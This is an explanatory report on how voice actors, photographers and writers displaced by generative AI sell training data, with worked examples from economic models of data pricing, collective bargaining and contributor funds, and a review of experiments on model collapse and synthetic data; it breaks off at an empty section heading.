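# Displaced Creative Workers as Suppliers of Data to AI Systems

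## What creative workers sell to AI producers and how they are paid

A displaced creative worker is someone who has lost all or much of their paid creative work to a new technology. In the 2020s that technology is often generative AI, which produces speech, pictures, video or text on request. The companies that build these systems need training data (the recordings, images, text or video from which a system learns), and the people whose work the systems take over are well placed to supply it. Voice actors, photographers, screenwriters and journalists have all sold to AI companies or to firms that buy on their behalf. Observers disagree about whether this trade could replace the sellers' lost livelihoods or will be short-lived, with prices falling towards nothing.

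Graue, a voice actor in Buenos Aires, lost narration work on a YouTube channel to an AI voice and also received offers to help train such voices. Fortune (2023), citing interviews by the news site Rest of World, reported that one client offered 10,000 pesos, about $52 at the official exchange rate, for 10,000 recorded words. Another actor described hours-long sessions of recording isolated words and letters in different tones. A third mentioned agreements that ruled out any later claim on the company's bank of voices.

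*A voiceover artist earns nearly $5K a month renting her voice* (Royle, 2026) describes a better-paid case. Victoria Lynn Carroll, whose bookings had also declined, spent about a day recording for each of two AI copies of her voice and now earns over $4,500 a month in commission from them. Ten thousand words take a little over an hour to read aloud at an ordinary pace, so neither actor recorded for long. Country, year and reputation explain part of the gap between a single payment of $52 and $4,500 every month, but much of it comes from what each actor sold and the form of payment.

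### Four things for sale

Voice actors can license recordings they have already made as training data. In *Voice Actor's Portfolio Finished Recordings*, a call on an actors' job board, the data marketplace Defined.ai asks for expressive speech that actors have already recorded and own the rights to. It offers to pay for a non-exclusive right to pass the files on to its clients, so the actor can sell them again elsewhere. This takes the seller almost no time. But performers often don't own the rights to their commissioned work, and buyers don't always ask permission. According to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Voiceover Actor Loses Contract After Voice Is Cloned* (2026), a client of the Sydney narrator Thomas Burt cancelled a contract halfway through and fed the finished recordings into an AI model. Burt's turnover has since fallen by 90 percent. Courts may yet decide how far companies can go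 without buying the data. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators allege the two companies used their voices to develop AI, and that the companies have asked judges to dismiss the cases.

Graue's client wanted new recordings made to order, for which the buyer sets the script, style and quantity. Almeda, Netzorg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 voice artists in Canada and the United States, most of them active in a union, for *Labor, Power, and Belonging*. A newcomer to the trade among them had seen three listings for AI training recordings, one of which offered a single payment of $300 for ten hours of audio. The newcomer saw little point in haggling because they expected the company to go to someone similar who would take less.

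A performer can also sell the right to make a digital replica, an AI-made performance in the recognisable voice or image of a real, identified performer. Fortune (2024) described how this works at Replica Studios, which sells a text-to-speech tool. Magee, an actor in Vancouver, records lines for each character in several moods, about 7,000 words per mood, for a total of several hours of audio. Once the company has cloned the voice, a paying subscriber can make it say almost anything within certain guidelines. The Recording Club, a Los Angeles studio that is casting fifty voices, pays $30 per hour of work and a separate one-time fee of $4,000 to $4,500 to license a synthetic voice to one client. The licence makes up roughly two thirds of the typical total of $6,510.

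AI companies mostly offer writers hourly work writing text or rating and correcting AI output. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost content-marketing work to ChatGPT. She found Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, through an advertisement promising $45 an hour and up. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Katya liked the work and began to plan around it, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes similarly unstable pay among film and television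 writers and editors, and the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* covers reporters doing the same kind of work.

### Forms of payment, and who stands in between

A buyout is one payment for all future uses. The $300 listing appears to be a buyout, and some of the rare jobs from large technology companies may also be buyouts. 404 Media's *Voiceover Artists Weigh the 'Faustian Bargain' of Lending Their Talents to AI* reported that one such job offered up to $80,000 for 19 hours. An hourly or per-unit fee pays for each hour worked, or for each word, song, picture or minute of video delivered. Workers earn more by doing more, until the buyer has enough.

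A contributor fund is a pool of money from data sales that a platform divides among the people whose work the data included. The stock-photo library Shutterstock runs one. A contributor's payment depends on the size of the pool and how many works it covers. If a $10 million fund were divided equally among 100 million pictures, a photographer with 1,000 of them would receive $100.

A residual is a further payment to a performer for the continued use or success of a recorded work. Carroll's commission works this way, since she earns money whenever an AI app answers a question in her voice. Residuals only work if someone counts the uses and the performer can trust the count.

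Four of the 15 artists in the study by Almeda and colleagues favoured a fixed-term licence, a middle option between a buyout and residuals. Advertising already uses such licences. One actor described a one-year licence for a fast-food commercial, during which no rival chain could hire the same voice. A client who wants a second year has to pay again. Equity New Zealand's *Voice Actor Generative AI Agreement* (2025), a union template, also restricts the buyer to uses of a performance that both sides have agreed in writing.

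Many of these sales go through intermediaries. Agencies bring offers to performers and take a commission. Stock libraries and publishers control thousands of works and license them in bulk. Online platforms can fill several roles. For example, Voices.com, the subject of The Logic's *Voice actors fear AI is coming for their jobs*, offers clients clones of its actors' voices and also prepares recordings for sale to AI developers.

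Intermediaries often keep the money from data deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025, of which only seven pay the person who made the work. They attribute this to scale, because a single creator has too little material to interest an AI lab. Buyers also can't judge data without inspecting it, and anyone who inspects it can copy it, so brokers become gatekeepers. Most deals stay private, and the list leans towards large licences of archives and catalogues, so it is weaker evidence about individual voice deals like Carroll's.

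Unions can set the terms on which their members sell. At the French newspaper Le Monde, union pressure won journalists a quarter of the revenue from AI licences. Unions can also tell members to stay out of a market. In *Attention All Members Who Do Audiobook Narration Work*, the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA told its members not to deal with companies that make voice replicas for audiobooks.

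### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

A synthetic performer is an AI-made voice or figure that corresponds to no identifiable real person, though real people may have contributed to it. Wolters Kluwer's *From Hollywood to Germany* compares the 2023 American screen actors' agreement with a 2025 German one, which defines "artificial performers" as blends of several performers' recordings in which no individual is recognisable.

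Suppose ten actors each record fifty hours for the same speech model. A customer who asks for the third actor's voice gets a digital replica. A customer who asks for a warm voice that sounds about forty years old may get a blend of all ten, which is a synthetic performer. The actors did the same work and the model learned from the same audio in both cases, but the replica represents an identifiable person. Listeners can recognise the third actor, the law in many places gives people some control over their own voice and face, and a producer who wants that actor can't substitute another. The third actor can therefore refuse, or set a price for each use. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, call voice both a biometric identifier and creative labour.

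When a performer is recognisable, the parties also have something to measure. The American and German agreements generally price a replica by the days the performer would have needed to shoot the scene in person. Nobody can work out such a figure for a blend. Each of the ten actors contributed a little, the company could have left any one of them out, and each actor's share is hard to determine even in principle. They can still be paid, but only for the training itself, such as through a session fee or a contributor fund.

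Whether a replica stays linked to the person it copies depends on the contract. Remie Michelle Clarke, a voice artist in Dublin, recorded thousands of sentences for Microsoft's text-to-speech software, and Marketplace's *AI is already taking jobs from some voice actors* (2023) describes how other companies later licensed her voice. One of them, Revoicer, sold it as "Olivia", with a different face. Michelle Clarke could charge $2,000 for a thirty-second recording, while a realistic clone cost $27 a month, the Press Herald reported. Although "Olivia" replicated Michelle Clarke's voice, it was sold as a synthetic performer, so customers had no reason to look for her.

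Being recognised doesn't guarantee payment either. The Chinese narrator Shen Anyu hears copies of his voice all over the internet, and friends who assume he is rich ask him for loans. He earns nothing from the copies. They have become so common that platforms now flag his real recordings as synthetic, according to Sixth Tone's *The Chinese Voice Actor Forced to Prove He's Human* (2026).

### What would count as a sustainable income

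Income is sustainable if it is enough to live on, recurs, continues as AI improves, and is available to ordinary workers as well as stars. A payment can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

A voice actor whose narration income falls from $4,000 to $1,000 a month loses $36,000 a year. A one-time buyout of $6,000 for fifty hours of recording would cover two months of that loss. Covering the full year would take six such sales, each to a buyer who has no use for the recordings already sold. The actor keeps the $6,000 however much AI improves, which is an advantage of cash up front, but improvement may mean that the next buyer needs five hours instead of fifty. The buyout's main strength is that many people can get one, because a company that wants many different voices will take ordinary ones. The Recording Club, for example, says it wants natural speakers rather than performers.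 That also leaves a trained actor with little to charge extra for.

Now suppose the company offers a residual of one cent for every minute of speech that the actor's replica produces. The platform has ten voices and turns out a million minutes a month. If customers spread their use evenly, each voice earns

$0.01 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10 = $1,000 a month.

After six months the residual has paid more than the buyout, but it covers only a third of the income gap. In the second year the platform has forty voices and two million minutes, and the residual drops to $500 a month. In the third year competition from cheaper voices cuts the rate to half a cent, and the residual drops to $250 a month. The actor therefore receives $12,000 in the first year, $6,000 in the second and $3,000 in the third. If the residual kept halving every year, the total would never exceed $24,000, which is four times the buyout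 but less than one year of income from the lost narration work.

If the minutes had quadrupled along with the voices, the actor would still be earning $1,000 a month in the second year. To keep making a living this way, actors need demand for AI speech to grow faster than the supply of voices, and they need the rate to hold. Use is also unlikely to be spread evenly across voices. If one popular voice takes half of the first year's million minutes, its owner makes $5,000 a month and the other nine make about $556 each.

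Carroll's $4,500 a month has been recurring so far, and for many people it would be a substantial income. Her earlier earnings were apparently much higher. According to NBC DFW's *33-year-old brings in an average of $20,910 a month*, a voice artist named Victoria Carroll, apparently the same person, averaged that amount at 33. Carroll says the AI income has made up for the work she lost, which suggests that much of her ordinary work survives. She made the replicas only this year, so nobody knows how the commission will hold up as better voices arrive. Royle warns that people without her experience should expect to earn much less.

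### Why music, stock photography and dubbing

AI voice and image deals are too recent to show what happens to prices over a decade or more. Recorded music, stock photography and dubbing have longer histories, and in each, workers sold work that later competed with them. Musicians played for records and film soundtracks, which then replaced live players in cinemas, on the radio and in bars. Photographers placed pictures with stock libraries, and clients who could license these had less reason to commission new shoots. Dubbing actors, who replace a film's original dialogue with speech in another language, record a part once for a production that may run for years, and developers can now use such recordings to train systems that dub without them. These trades also tried the main forms of payment, including flat fees, royalties, shared funds and follow-up payments, so it is possible to see which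 forms kept paying and who received the money.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because old recordings replaced only repeat performances, while a trained model can produce new ones. A dance hall with a jukebox could do without a band playing last year's song, but somebody still had to hire musicians to record this year's. Each new record, advertisement or film brought some paid work. Now a model can replace some of that work as well. Storytel, a Swedish audiobook company, lets listeners swap a book's narrator for another voice, and Fokus' *Vem är egentligen rösten?* (2026) notes that the choices have included an AI version of the actor Stefan Sauk, which can narrate books he has never read aloud. The older trades may therefore make the prospects for today's sellers look better than they are, since new sessions kept some musicians and dubbing actors employed. Stock photography comes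 closest to the present case, because a client who wanted a picture of an office meeting rarely cared which meeting, so an old photograph could often be used instead of a new one.

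## What economic models say about the price of a creator's data

An old photograph can take the place of a new one because licensing it doesn't use it up. Economists call such a good nonrival, meaning that many people can use it at once without diminishing it. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) contrasts a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time, which one person's use takes away from everyone else, with a million labelled images, which any number of companies can learn from at the same time. An actor's hour in the studio is like the accountant's hour, but the recording is like the images. Most economic arguments about what creators can charge for training data start from this difference.

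### Why prices tend to fall

Nonrivalry can help sellers because they can sell the same data more than once. An actor who spends ten hours making recordings and sells them to one company for $300 earns $30 an hour. If five companies buy the same files at that price, the actor earns $150 an hour. Jones and Tonetti are similarly hopeful about the data that people generate as consumers. Companies that own such data may hoard it to keep it from rivals, whereas people who own their data would sell it to every interested buyer. In the numerical examples, ownership by individuals comes close to the best outcome for the economy as a whole.

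Because data is nonrival, buyers don't have to compete for it. Two studios that want the same actor on the same morning have to bid against each other, but two AI companies that want the same recording can each have a copy, so neither gains by outbidding the other. Sellers still compete. Another copy costs almost nothing to supply, so a seller would rather take $200 than lose the sale to someone with similar recordings. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that this competition pushes the price of information towards zero, and that producers of information have earned a return only where something limited copying, such as intellectual property law, secrecy or a monopoly.

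This applies most directly to existing recordings, because the actor has already done the work and may accept almost anything for another copy. A company that wants new recordings has to pay at least enough to bring someone into the studio. That minimum covers the actor's day but doesn't replace the other income the actor has lost. It doesn't arise for the consumer data that Jones and Tonetti discuss, which are a by-product of driving or shopping.

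Each additional recording is also worth less to a buyer as its collection grows. Jones and Tonetti cite research on Amazon's sales forecasts, which found that forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data. Suppose a speech model's value to its developer likewise equals $1,000 times the square root of the number of hours of speech it learns from. The first hour is then worth $1,000. The 101st hour adds about $50, the 10,001st adds $5, and the hour after the millionth adds 50 cents.

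*Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) assumes that the gains from additional data eventually shrink, based on machine-learning experiments and fieldwork among companies that buy data for AI. Companies with large collections will pay little for more of the same, and buying in stages makes sense for a company that doesn't know how soon the gains will shrink. When developers train on the largest collections, the value of any single work is often close to zero, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Rare material can still be valuable. For example, a hospital with many unusual cases is more useful to a medical AI developer than one whose patients resemble those already in the data. A voice actor who speaks a language with few recordings may be in a similar position, at least until the buyer has enough of that language.

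### How one seller lowers another's price

A data externality occurs when one person's data reveals or replaces what another person could sell, lowering the other's price. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, developed the idea for privacy. In their simplest example, a platform wants to learn about two users. Each user's information is worth 1 to the platform, and the first user values privacy at only ½, so that user sells. If the two users are almost identical, the platform now knows nearly everything about the second user as well. The second user has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. That sale in turn reveals nearly everything about the first user, who can then charge almost nothing either. The platform gets both users' data for a price near zero, even if the second user cares a great deal about privacy.

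In a more realistic version, each person's data is an imperfect guide to that person, and both users value their privacy at 1. If the two users are uncorrelated, each receives 0.5. If the correlation between them is 0.9, Acemoglu and colleagues' formula gives each about 0.22. The platform then pays 0.44 for both users' data, less than the 0.5 it would pay for one user's data alone. They also prove that a user's price never rises when more people share, and that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make things worse.

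Creators mostly sell data for money rather than guard it for privacy, so the externality affects them mainly by reducing what a buyer will pay. A company that already has one warm, middle-aged voice has less need for another. Suppose one such voice is worth 100 to the company and a second, similar voice adds 10. An actor selling alone could ask for nearly 100. If two actors each ask for 60, the company buys only one voice. The actor left out offers 55, the other drops to 50, and they continue until the price reaches 10. At that price the company buys both voices, paying 20 for a pair worth 110, and neither actor needs to go lower.

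If a third similar voice would add only 1, the price falls to 1 each. Three actors then receive 3 in total, while a single actor could have received almost 100. If a recording session costs each actor 20 in time and studio hire, nobody will record for less, so the company hires one actor for about 20 and the others get no work.

In general, an actor can charge what the company would lose without that actor. If the second voice spoke a different language and added 90, each actor could charge about 90. This suggests that creators should make their work as distinctive as possible, but *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which one dominant AI company underpays original work. The company sets prices, and creators then decide how much effort to put into their work. The prices are too low to bring out the effort that would be best for society, and the shortfall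 is largest for the most original creators, because the company prefers representative material. The paper measures this "originality penalty" against the social ideal, so original creators might still earn more than others.

The penalty appears even though creators in the model own their work and can sell it without legal or practical obstacles, so stronger copyright alone wouldn't remove it. In a longer-run version of the model, creators come to rely on a good AI system, and their work becomes more alike. The system then gets worse even if the company keeps buying new material. A displaced creator who uses AI to produce training data faster may therefore be selling less useful data.

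### Data as labour

Some economists attribute the low pay people receive for their data to unequal bargaining power. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) proposes that companies treat data at least partly as the product of work and pay people for it. It describes the largest platforms as monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can hold prices down. A Brookings summary by the same economists, also titled *Should we treat data as labor?*, presents paid data work as a source of income and meaning in a world where many traditional occupations have disappeared. The economists focus mainly on data that everyone produces online, such as reviews and photo tags, but their argument applies at least as well to displaced creative workers.

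Published deals are consistent with this account. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. The disclosed amounts add up to $677.3 million, while the only disclosed amount for a revenue-sharing deal is about $2,500. These figures are very incomplete, because 57 of the 73 deals give no amount.

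Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest three remedies: competition, a data labour movement and regulation, which might include a minimum wage for data. Competition between buyers probably won't be enough. According to the Brookings summary, large platforms have economies of scale that make them hard to challenge, and each competitor can buy its own copy of the same data without raising the price. The proposal therefore depends mainly on collective bargaining.

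In the example of the two voices, if the actors agreed to sell only as a pair, the company would pay up to 110, or 55 each, instead of 10 each. In the speech-model example, 10,000 hours are worth $100,000 in total, although the last hour adds only $5. If the company pays every seller $5 an hour, it spends $50,000 and keeps the other half of the value. A union that controlled all 10,000 hours could ask for as much as $10 an hour.

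Collective bargaining gives sellers a larger part of the data's value, but it can't stop the average value of an hour from falling as the collection grows. A million hours would be worth $1 million in total, so even a perfectly organised union couldn't get more than $1 an hour.

A union also has to represent nearly everyone who could supply a substitute. Suppose the two actors form a union, and a third actor with a similar voice stays outside and sells cheaply. The company can get a voice worth 100 from the outsider, and the union's two voices would add only 11, so its members can ask for 5.50 each instead of 55. Outsiders are easy to find because recordings cross borders at no cost. In an extract from their book *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl call the market for data work international and almost unregulated by governments.

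The union must also be able to withhold something the buyer still needs. Posner and Weyl imagine a data union that tells its members to stop using Facebook or Google for a day. The platform would lose both data and advertising revenue, since its data workers are also its customers. The union could even route members' access through its own software and cut off that access during a strike. Voice actors have much less leverage, because they are rarely important customers of the companies that clone voices, and recordings they have already delivered remain usable during a strike. A creators' union can only withhold new work and refuse to renew expiring licences.

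Competition law may hinder joint bargaining, since self-employed sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Posner and Weyl note that the organiser of a data strike would need to be set up as a labour union to avoid antitrust charges. Vincent and colleagues want governments to create safe harbours, rules that explicitly protect joint bargaining.

Finally, the union has to divide the money. The intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose bargains for all creators at once and pays each according to their contribution. Their formula draws on the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every possible order of joining. In the example, each voice adds 100 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so each is credited with 55. Dai and colleagues assume that everyone has full information and that the intermediary acts faithfully for its members. They present the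 scheme as a first step. Posner and Weyl acknowledge that data unions could abuse their power.

### A model in which displaced creators remain as suppliers

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) has a more hopeful result, without collective bargaining. In its model, creators who lose all their customers can earn more from data than they used to earn from sales. But they can lose those customers because the platform has to pay them for data.

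The model has one platform, such as a stock-image library, and two creators who sell through it. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line of length 1, with the weaker creator at one end and the stronger creator at the other. A customer's benefit from buying a work is its quality, minus its price, minus the distance between the customer's taste and the creator's style. The platform sets a single price for both creators' work and pays them a share α of their sales. Each creator's cost of remaining on the platform is φ times the quality of their work.

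The platform then trains an AI on both creators' work. The AI can match any customer's taste exactly, so distance no longer matters. Its output quality is the average of the two creators' quality plus the quality it had before this training (q_base). If a creator leaves, the platform loses that creator's data, the AI gets worse, and customers have to put more effort into prompting it.

Luo and colleagues compare two policies. Without compensation, creators who sell on the platform must let it train on their work, and it keeps all the AI revenue. With compensation, creators may refuse to contribute, and the platform pays the same share α of its AI revenue into a pool that contributors divide equally. They model the pool on Shutterstock's contributor fund.

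Suppose the stronger creator has quality qH = 0.8 and the weaker one qL = 0.6, with α = 0.3, φ = 0.03 and q_base = 0. Before the AI arrives, the platform charges 0.35 for either creator's work. Of the customers, 25 percent buy from the weaker creator, 45 percent from the stronger one, and the rest buy nothing. The weaker creator receives 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.026, and remaining on the platform costs her 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018.

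Proposition 2 gives the outcome without compensation. The platform charges 0.70 for AI content, which is the most any customer will pay. It keeps all of this but only 70 percent of the price of a creator's work, so it wants to make the creators' work expensive and move customers to the AI. If it goes too far, the weaker creator will leave and take her data with her. At a price P, a fraction 0.6 − P of customers still buy from her, and she receives 0.3 × P × (0.6 − P). The platform raises P until this only just covers her cost of 0.018:

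P = (qL + s) ÷ 2, where s = √(qL² − 4φqL ÷ α) = √0.12 ≈ 0.346.

This gives a price of 0.473. Her share of customers is (qL − s) ÷ 2, or about 0.127, and her income is 0.3 × 0.127 × 0.473 = 0.018.

Proposition 3 gives the outcome with compensation. The weaker creator's half of the pool now covers her cost even if nobody buys her work. No customer will pay more than 0.60 for that work, but every customer will pay 0.70 for AI content. The platform keeps the same 70 percent of both, so it gains whenever one of her customers switches. It raises the price of the creators' work to

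P = (3qH + qL) ÷ 4 + q_base ÷ 2 = 0.75,

and her sales fall to zero. The stronger creator keeps the 5 percent of customers whose tastes are closest to that creator's style, because they will pay more than 0.70 for work that suits them. The other 95 percent use the AI, which brings in 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. The creators' pool is 30 percent of this, or 0.1995, and each creator receives about 0.100 from it.

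The table gives the results of the same formulas for everyone involved. Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they paid.

| | Before AI | AI without compensation | AI with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Price of AI content | none | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 25% | 13% | 0% |
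| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 45% | 33% | 5% |
| Customers who use the AI | none | 55% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's gross income | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.100 |
| Stronger creator's gross income | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.111 |
| Platform's profit | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

In the last two columns, the AI has the same quality and price, and both creators supply data. Compensation increases displacement because it gives the platform another way to keep the weaker creator's data. Without compensation, the platform has to leave her enough customers that she chooses to stay. A payment from the pool keeps her there instead, so the platform no longer has a reason to protect her sales.

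The weaker creator is nonetheless much better off. Her gross income is almost four times what it was before the AI, and her net income, after subtracting her cost of 0.018, rises from about 0.008 to 0.082. Her income also keeps rising as AI improves. If q_base increases to 0.1, the AI takes the whole market, and each creator receives 0.12. At 0.3, each receives 0.15. Without compensation, the weaker creator still gets 0.018, however good the AI becomes. In this model, then, both creators receive recurring income from their data, even as AI improves.

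Compensation leaves customers worse off. Those who liked the weaker creator's work could buy it for 0.35 before the AI arrived and for 0.47 afterward if creators were not compensated. With compensation, it costs more than any of them would pay, so they buy AI content at the highest price they are willing to pay for it, and consumer surplus almost disappears. Total surplus for the platform, creators and customers still rises, from about 0.62 without compensation to 0.66 with it, because the AI suits most customers better than the work it replaces.

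In this example, the platform also loses, earning 0.49 with compensation and 0.53 without. It would compensate creators only if φ were above about 0.036, where the sales needed to keep the weaker creator cost more than the pool. At φ = 0.03, she receives the higher income only if a law or other outside pressure requires it.

Luo and colleagues also vary several features of the model, including how hard the AI is to prompt. When prompting is harder, customers find the AI less attractive, so the platform has to charge less for it. With the numbers above, the weaker creator regains customers only when the extra effort exceeds about 0.24, roughly a third of the AI's quality of 0.70.

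In another variation, the weaker creator's data contributes less to the AI's quality. An equal division of the pool covers her costs even when that contribution is close to zero, provided the stronger creator's quality is at least 1.41 times hers. The ratio in the example is 1.33, so this result doesn't apply to it. The weaker creator keeps her income because the AI still needs her data to serve customers who like her style.

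A third variation divides the pool by contribution to quality. This doesn't change any customer's choice, but in the example the weaker creator's payment falls from 0.100 to 0.086, and the stronger creator gets the difference. If the weaker creator's data also contributes much less per unit of quality than the stronger creator's, her payment may no longer cover her costs.

### What the result depends on

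The two creators in the model of Luo and colleagues have more power than the two actors in the earlier example. Each actor's voice could replace most of the other's, so the second added only 10. In this model, the AI needs both creators. With data from only one, it can't earn anything alongside that creator's own sales, and without data from either, it can't earn anything. It is unclear how often real creators are this hard to replace.

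Suppose the platform could train on a free public archive instead and reach a quality of 0.65 with no extra prompting effort. It could then sell AI content to every customer at 0.65 and keep all the revenue. The two creators' data would raise that price to only 0.70, so the platform would pay them at most 0.05 in total, or 0.025 each. That is a quarter of what the pool gives the weaker creator and slightly less than her sales income before AI. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that public datasets hold down prices in commercial data markets in this way.

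The creators also need to be able to withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fits licences that need renewal, or creators who keep producing new work, better than it fits permanent rights. After a buyout, the platform could keep using the data even if both creators left. With the numbers above, its best choice would be to price their work out of the market, sell AI content to everyone and keep the full 0.70. The creators would receive nothing beyond the original payment. The weaker creator would also lose the protection she has without compensation, since the platform protects her sales only to keep her data.

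The model also fixes the creators' share of AI revenue at the same 30 percent they receive from their own sales. Luo and colleagues chose this for simplicity, and it accounts for much of the creators' gain. At the prices in the example, the weaker creator would remain for any AI share above about 5.4 percent, because she would have no customers if she refused to contribute. A platform that could choose the rate would have good reason to pay close to that minimum. Its profit would then be about 0.66, more than under either policy in the table. The weaker creator would lose her customers and be no better off, with an income of 0.018 again.

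The number of contributors probably matters most. Suppose the weaker creator in the example earned $30,000 a year before AI. The AI would then earn $760,000, and the creators' pool would be $228,000. Two contributors would receive $114,000 each. If the market stays the same size and more people share the pool, eight contributors would receive $28,500 each, less than the weaker creator earned before AI. A thousand would receive $228 each, and a million would receive 23 cents each.

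A platform with more creators would usually also have more customers, so the pool would grow too. The useful figure is therefore AI revenue per contributor. At a 30 percent share, the AI must earn $100,000 a year per contributor to pay each one $30,000. That comes to $100 million a year for a platform with a thousand contributors and $100 billion for one with a million. Stock libraries have very many contributors, and their actual payouts are a better guide than the two-person model.

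A larger number of contributors also weakens each one's threat to leave. If a thousand creators contributed equally to the AI's quality, losing one would reduce that quality by about a tenth of a percent, and someone with a similar style could probably serve the same customers. In the market worth $760,000, the loss would cost the platform about $760 a year. The platform wouldn't give up much more than that to keep one creator, whether by paying for their data or by protecting their sales. The creators' combined data would still be worth a great deal to the platform, so they would again depend on bargaining together or on a law that fixes their share.

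## Experiments on how much new human work AI systems need

Creators can make a living from their data only if buyers keep paying for it. Machine-learning researchers rarely study payments, but their experiments show how well AI systems perform when developers train them on old human work, on AI-generated substitutes, or without a particular person's work. Even if AI systems always need some human data, an individual creator may earn nothing because someone else can supply it, or be paid only once because a single purchase is enough.

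### Training on AI output

Developers increasingly train AI systems on synthetic data, meaning material that other AI systems generated. The best-known reason to doubt that it can replace human work is model collapse, in which models trained on AI output get worse with each generation.

Suppose one picture in a collection of 1,000 is a linocut, and a model learns the proportions of the collection perfectly. If it generates 1,000 new pictures, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is a linocut. In that case, a second model trained only on the new pictures can't make linocuts, and neither can any model trained on its output. Other rare styles disappear in the same way, until the pictures all look alike. Real models also make mistakes, which the next model copies.

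Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained OPT-125m, a small language model released by Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then gave it passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had it write the next 64. The next model trained on this output, and so on for several generations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers mixed in a random 10 percent of the original text each time, performance fell only slightly. This was not new human text, so a developer could buy it once and keep using it.

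Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this more directly in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, errors rose with every generation. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, errors stayed level or fell, even though only a fifth of the fifth model's training data was original. However, older AI models had written the "original" stories, which were simple and may have had few rare features to lose. In a similar test on photographs of faces, errors rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses.

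Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, say that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows.

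Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, since developers don't delete their old data, but they expect models to lose some rare material.

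*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that avoiding collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. This greater need would help sellers only if the data had to be new. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading AI labs already hold large stores of human text. Shumailov and colleagues think that developers will also need a continuing supply of text that AI didn't write, but their experiment didn't test this.

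A buyer of training data cares more about whether synthetic data can replace human data now than about collapse over many generations. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 language models to test this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Their synthetic text included web pages that an AI had rewritten and textbook chapters that it had written from keywords. Training on rewritten pages alone worked no better than training on ordinary web text, and training on textbook chapters alone worked clearly worse. But in large training runs, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

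Suppose a developer needs 900 billion tokens of web text to reach a certain level of performance. With the mixture, 90 to 180 billion tokens would be enough, including 60 to 120 billion of web text. The rest would be AI rewrites of human-written pages, so the developer would still need human writing, but much less of it. Commercial developers already train on such mixtures. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text.

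*It's All Training* (2026) took this much further. Its researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities started mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and had AI models turn each passage into about a hundred questions and answers, producing almost 80 billion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters, trained only on this material, beat two otherwise identical models trained on human-written text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents. It led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. It did poorly compared with other small models on tests of broad web knowledge, which its sources didn't cover.

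The model also depended on human work because a leading AI system, trained on a great deal of human writing, supplied the examples from which the smaller AI models learned to write questions and answers. This is an indirect form of the data externality described earlier, since a developer who can't or won't buy a writer's work can use the output of a system that learned from thousands of other writers. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found the same benefit on a small scale. With a fixed amount of real text, a small model improved if it first trained on good synthetic text, and more synthetic text helped more.

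### Copying and creating voices

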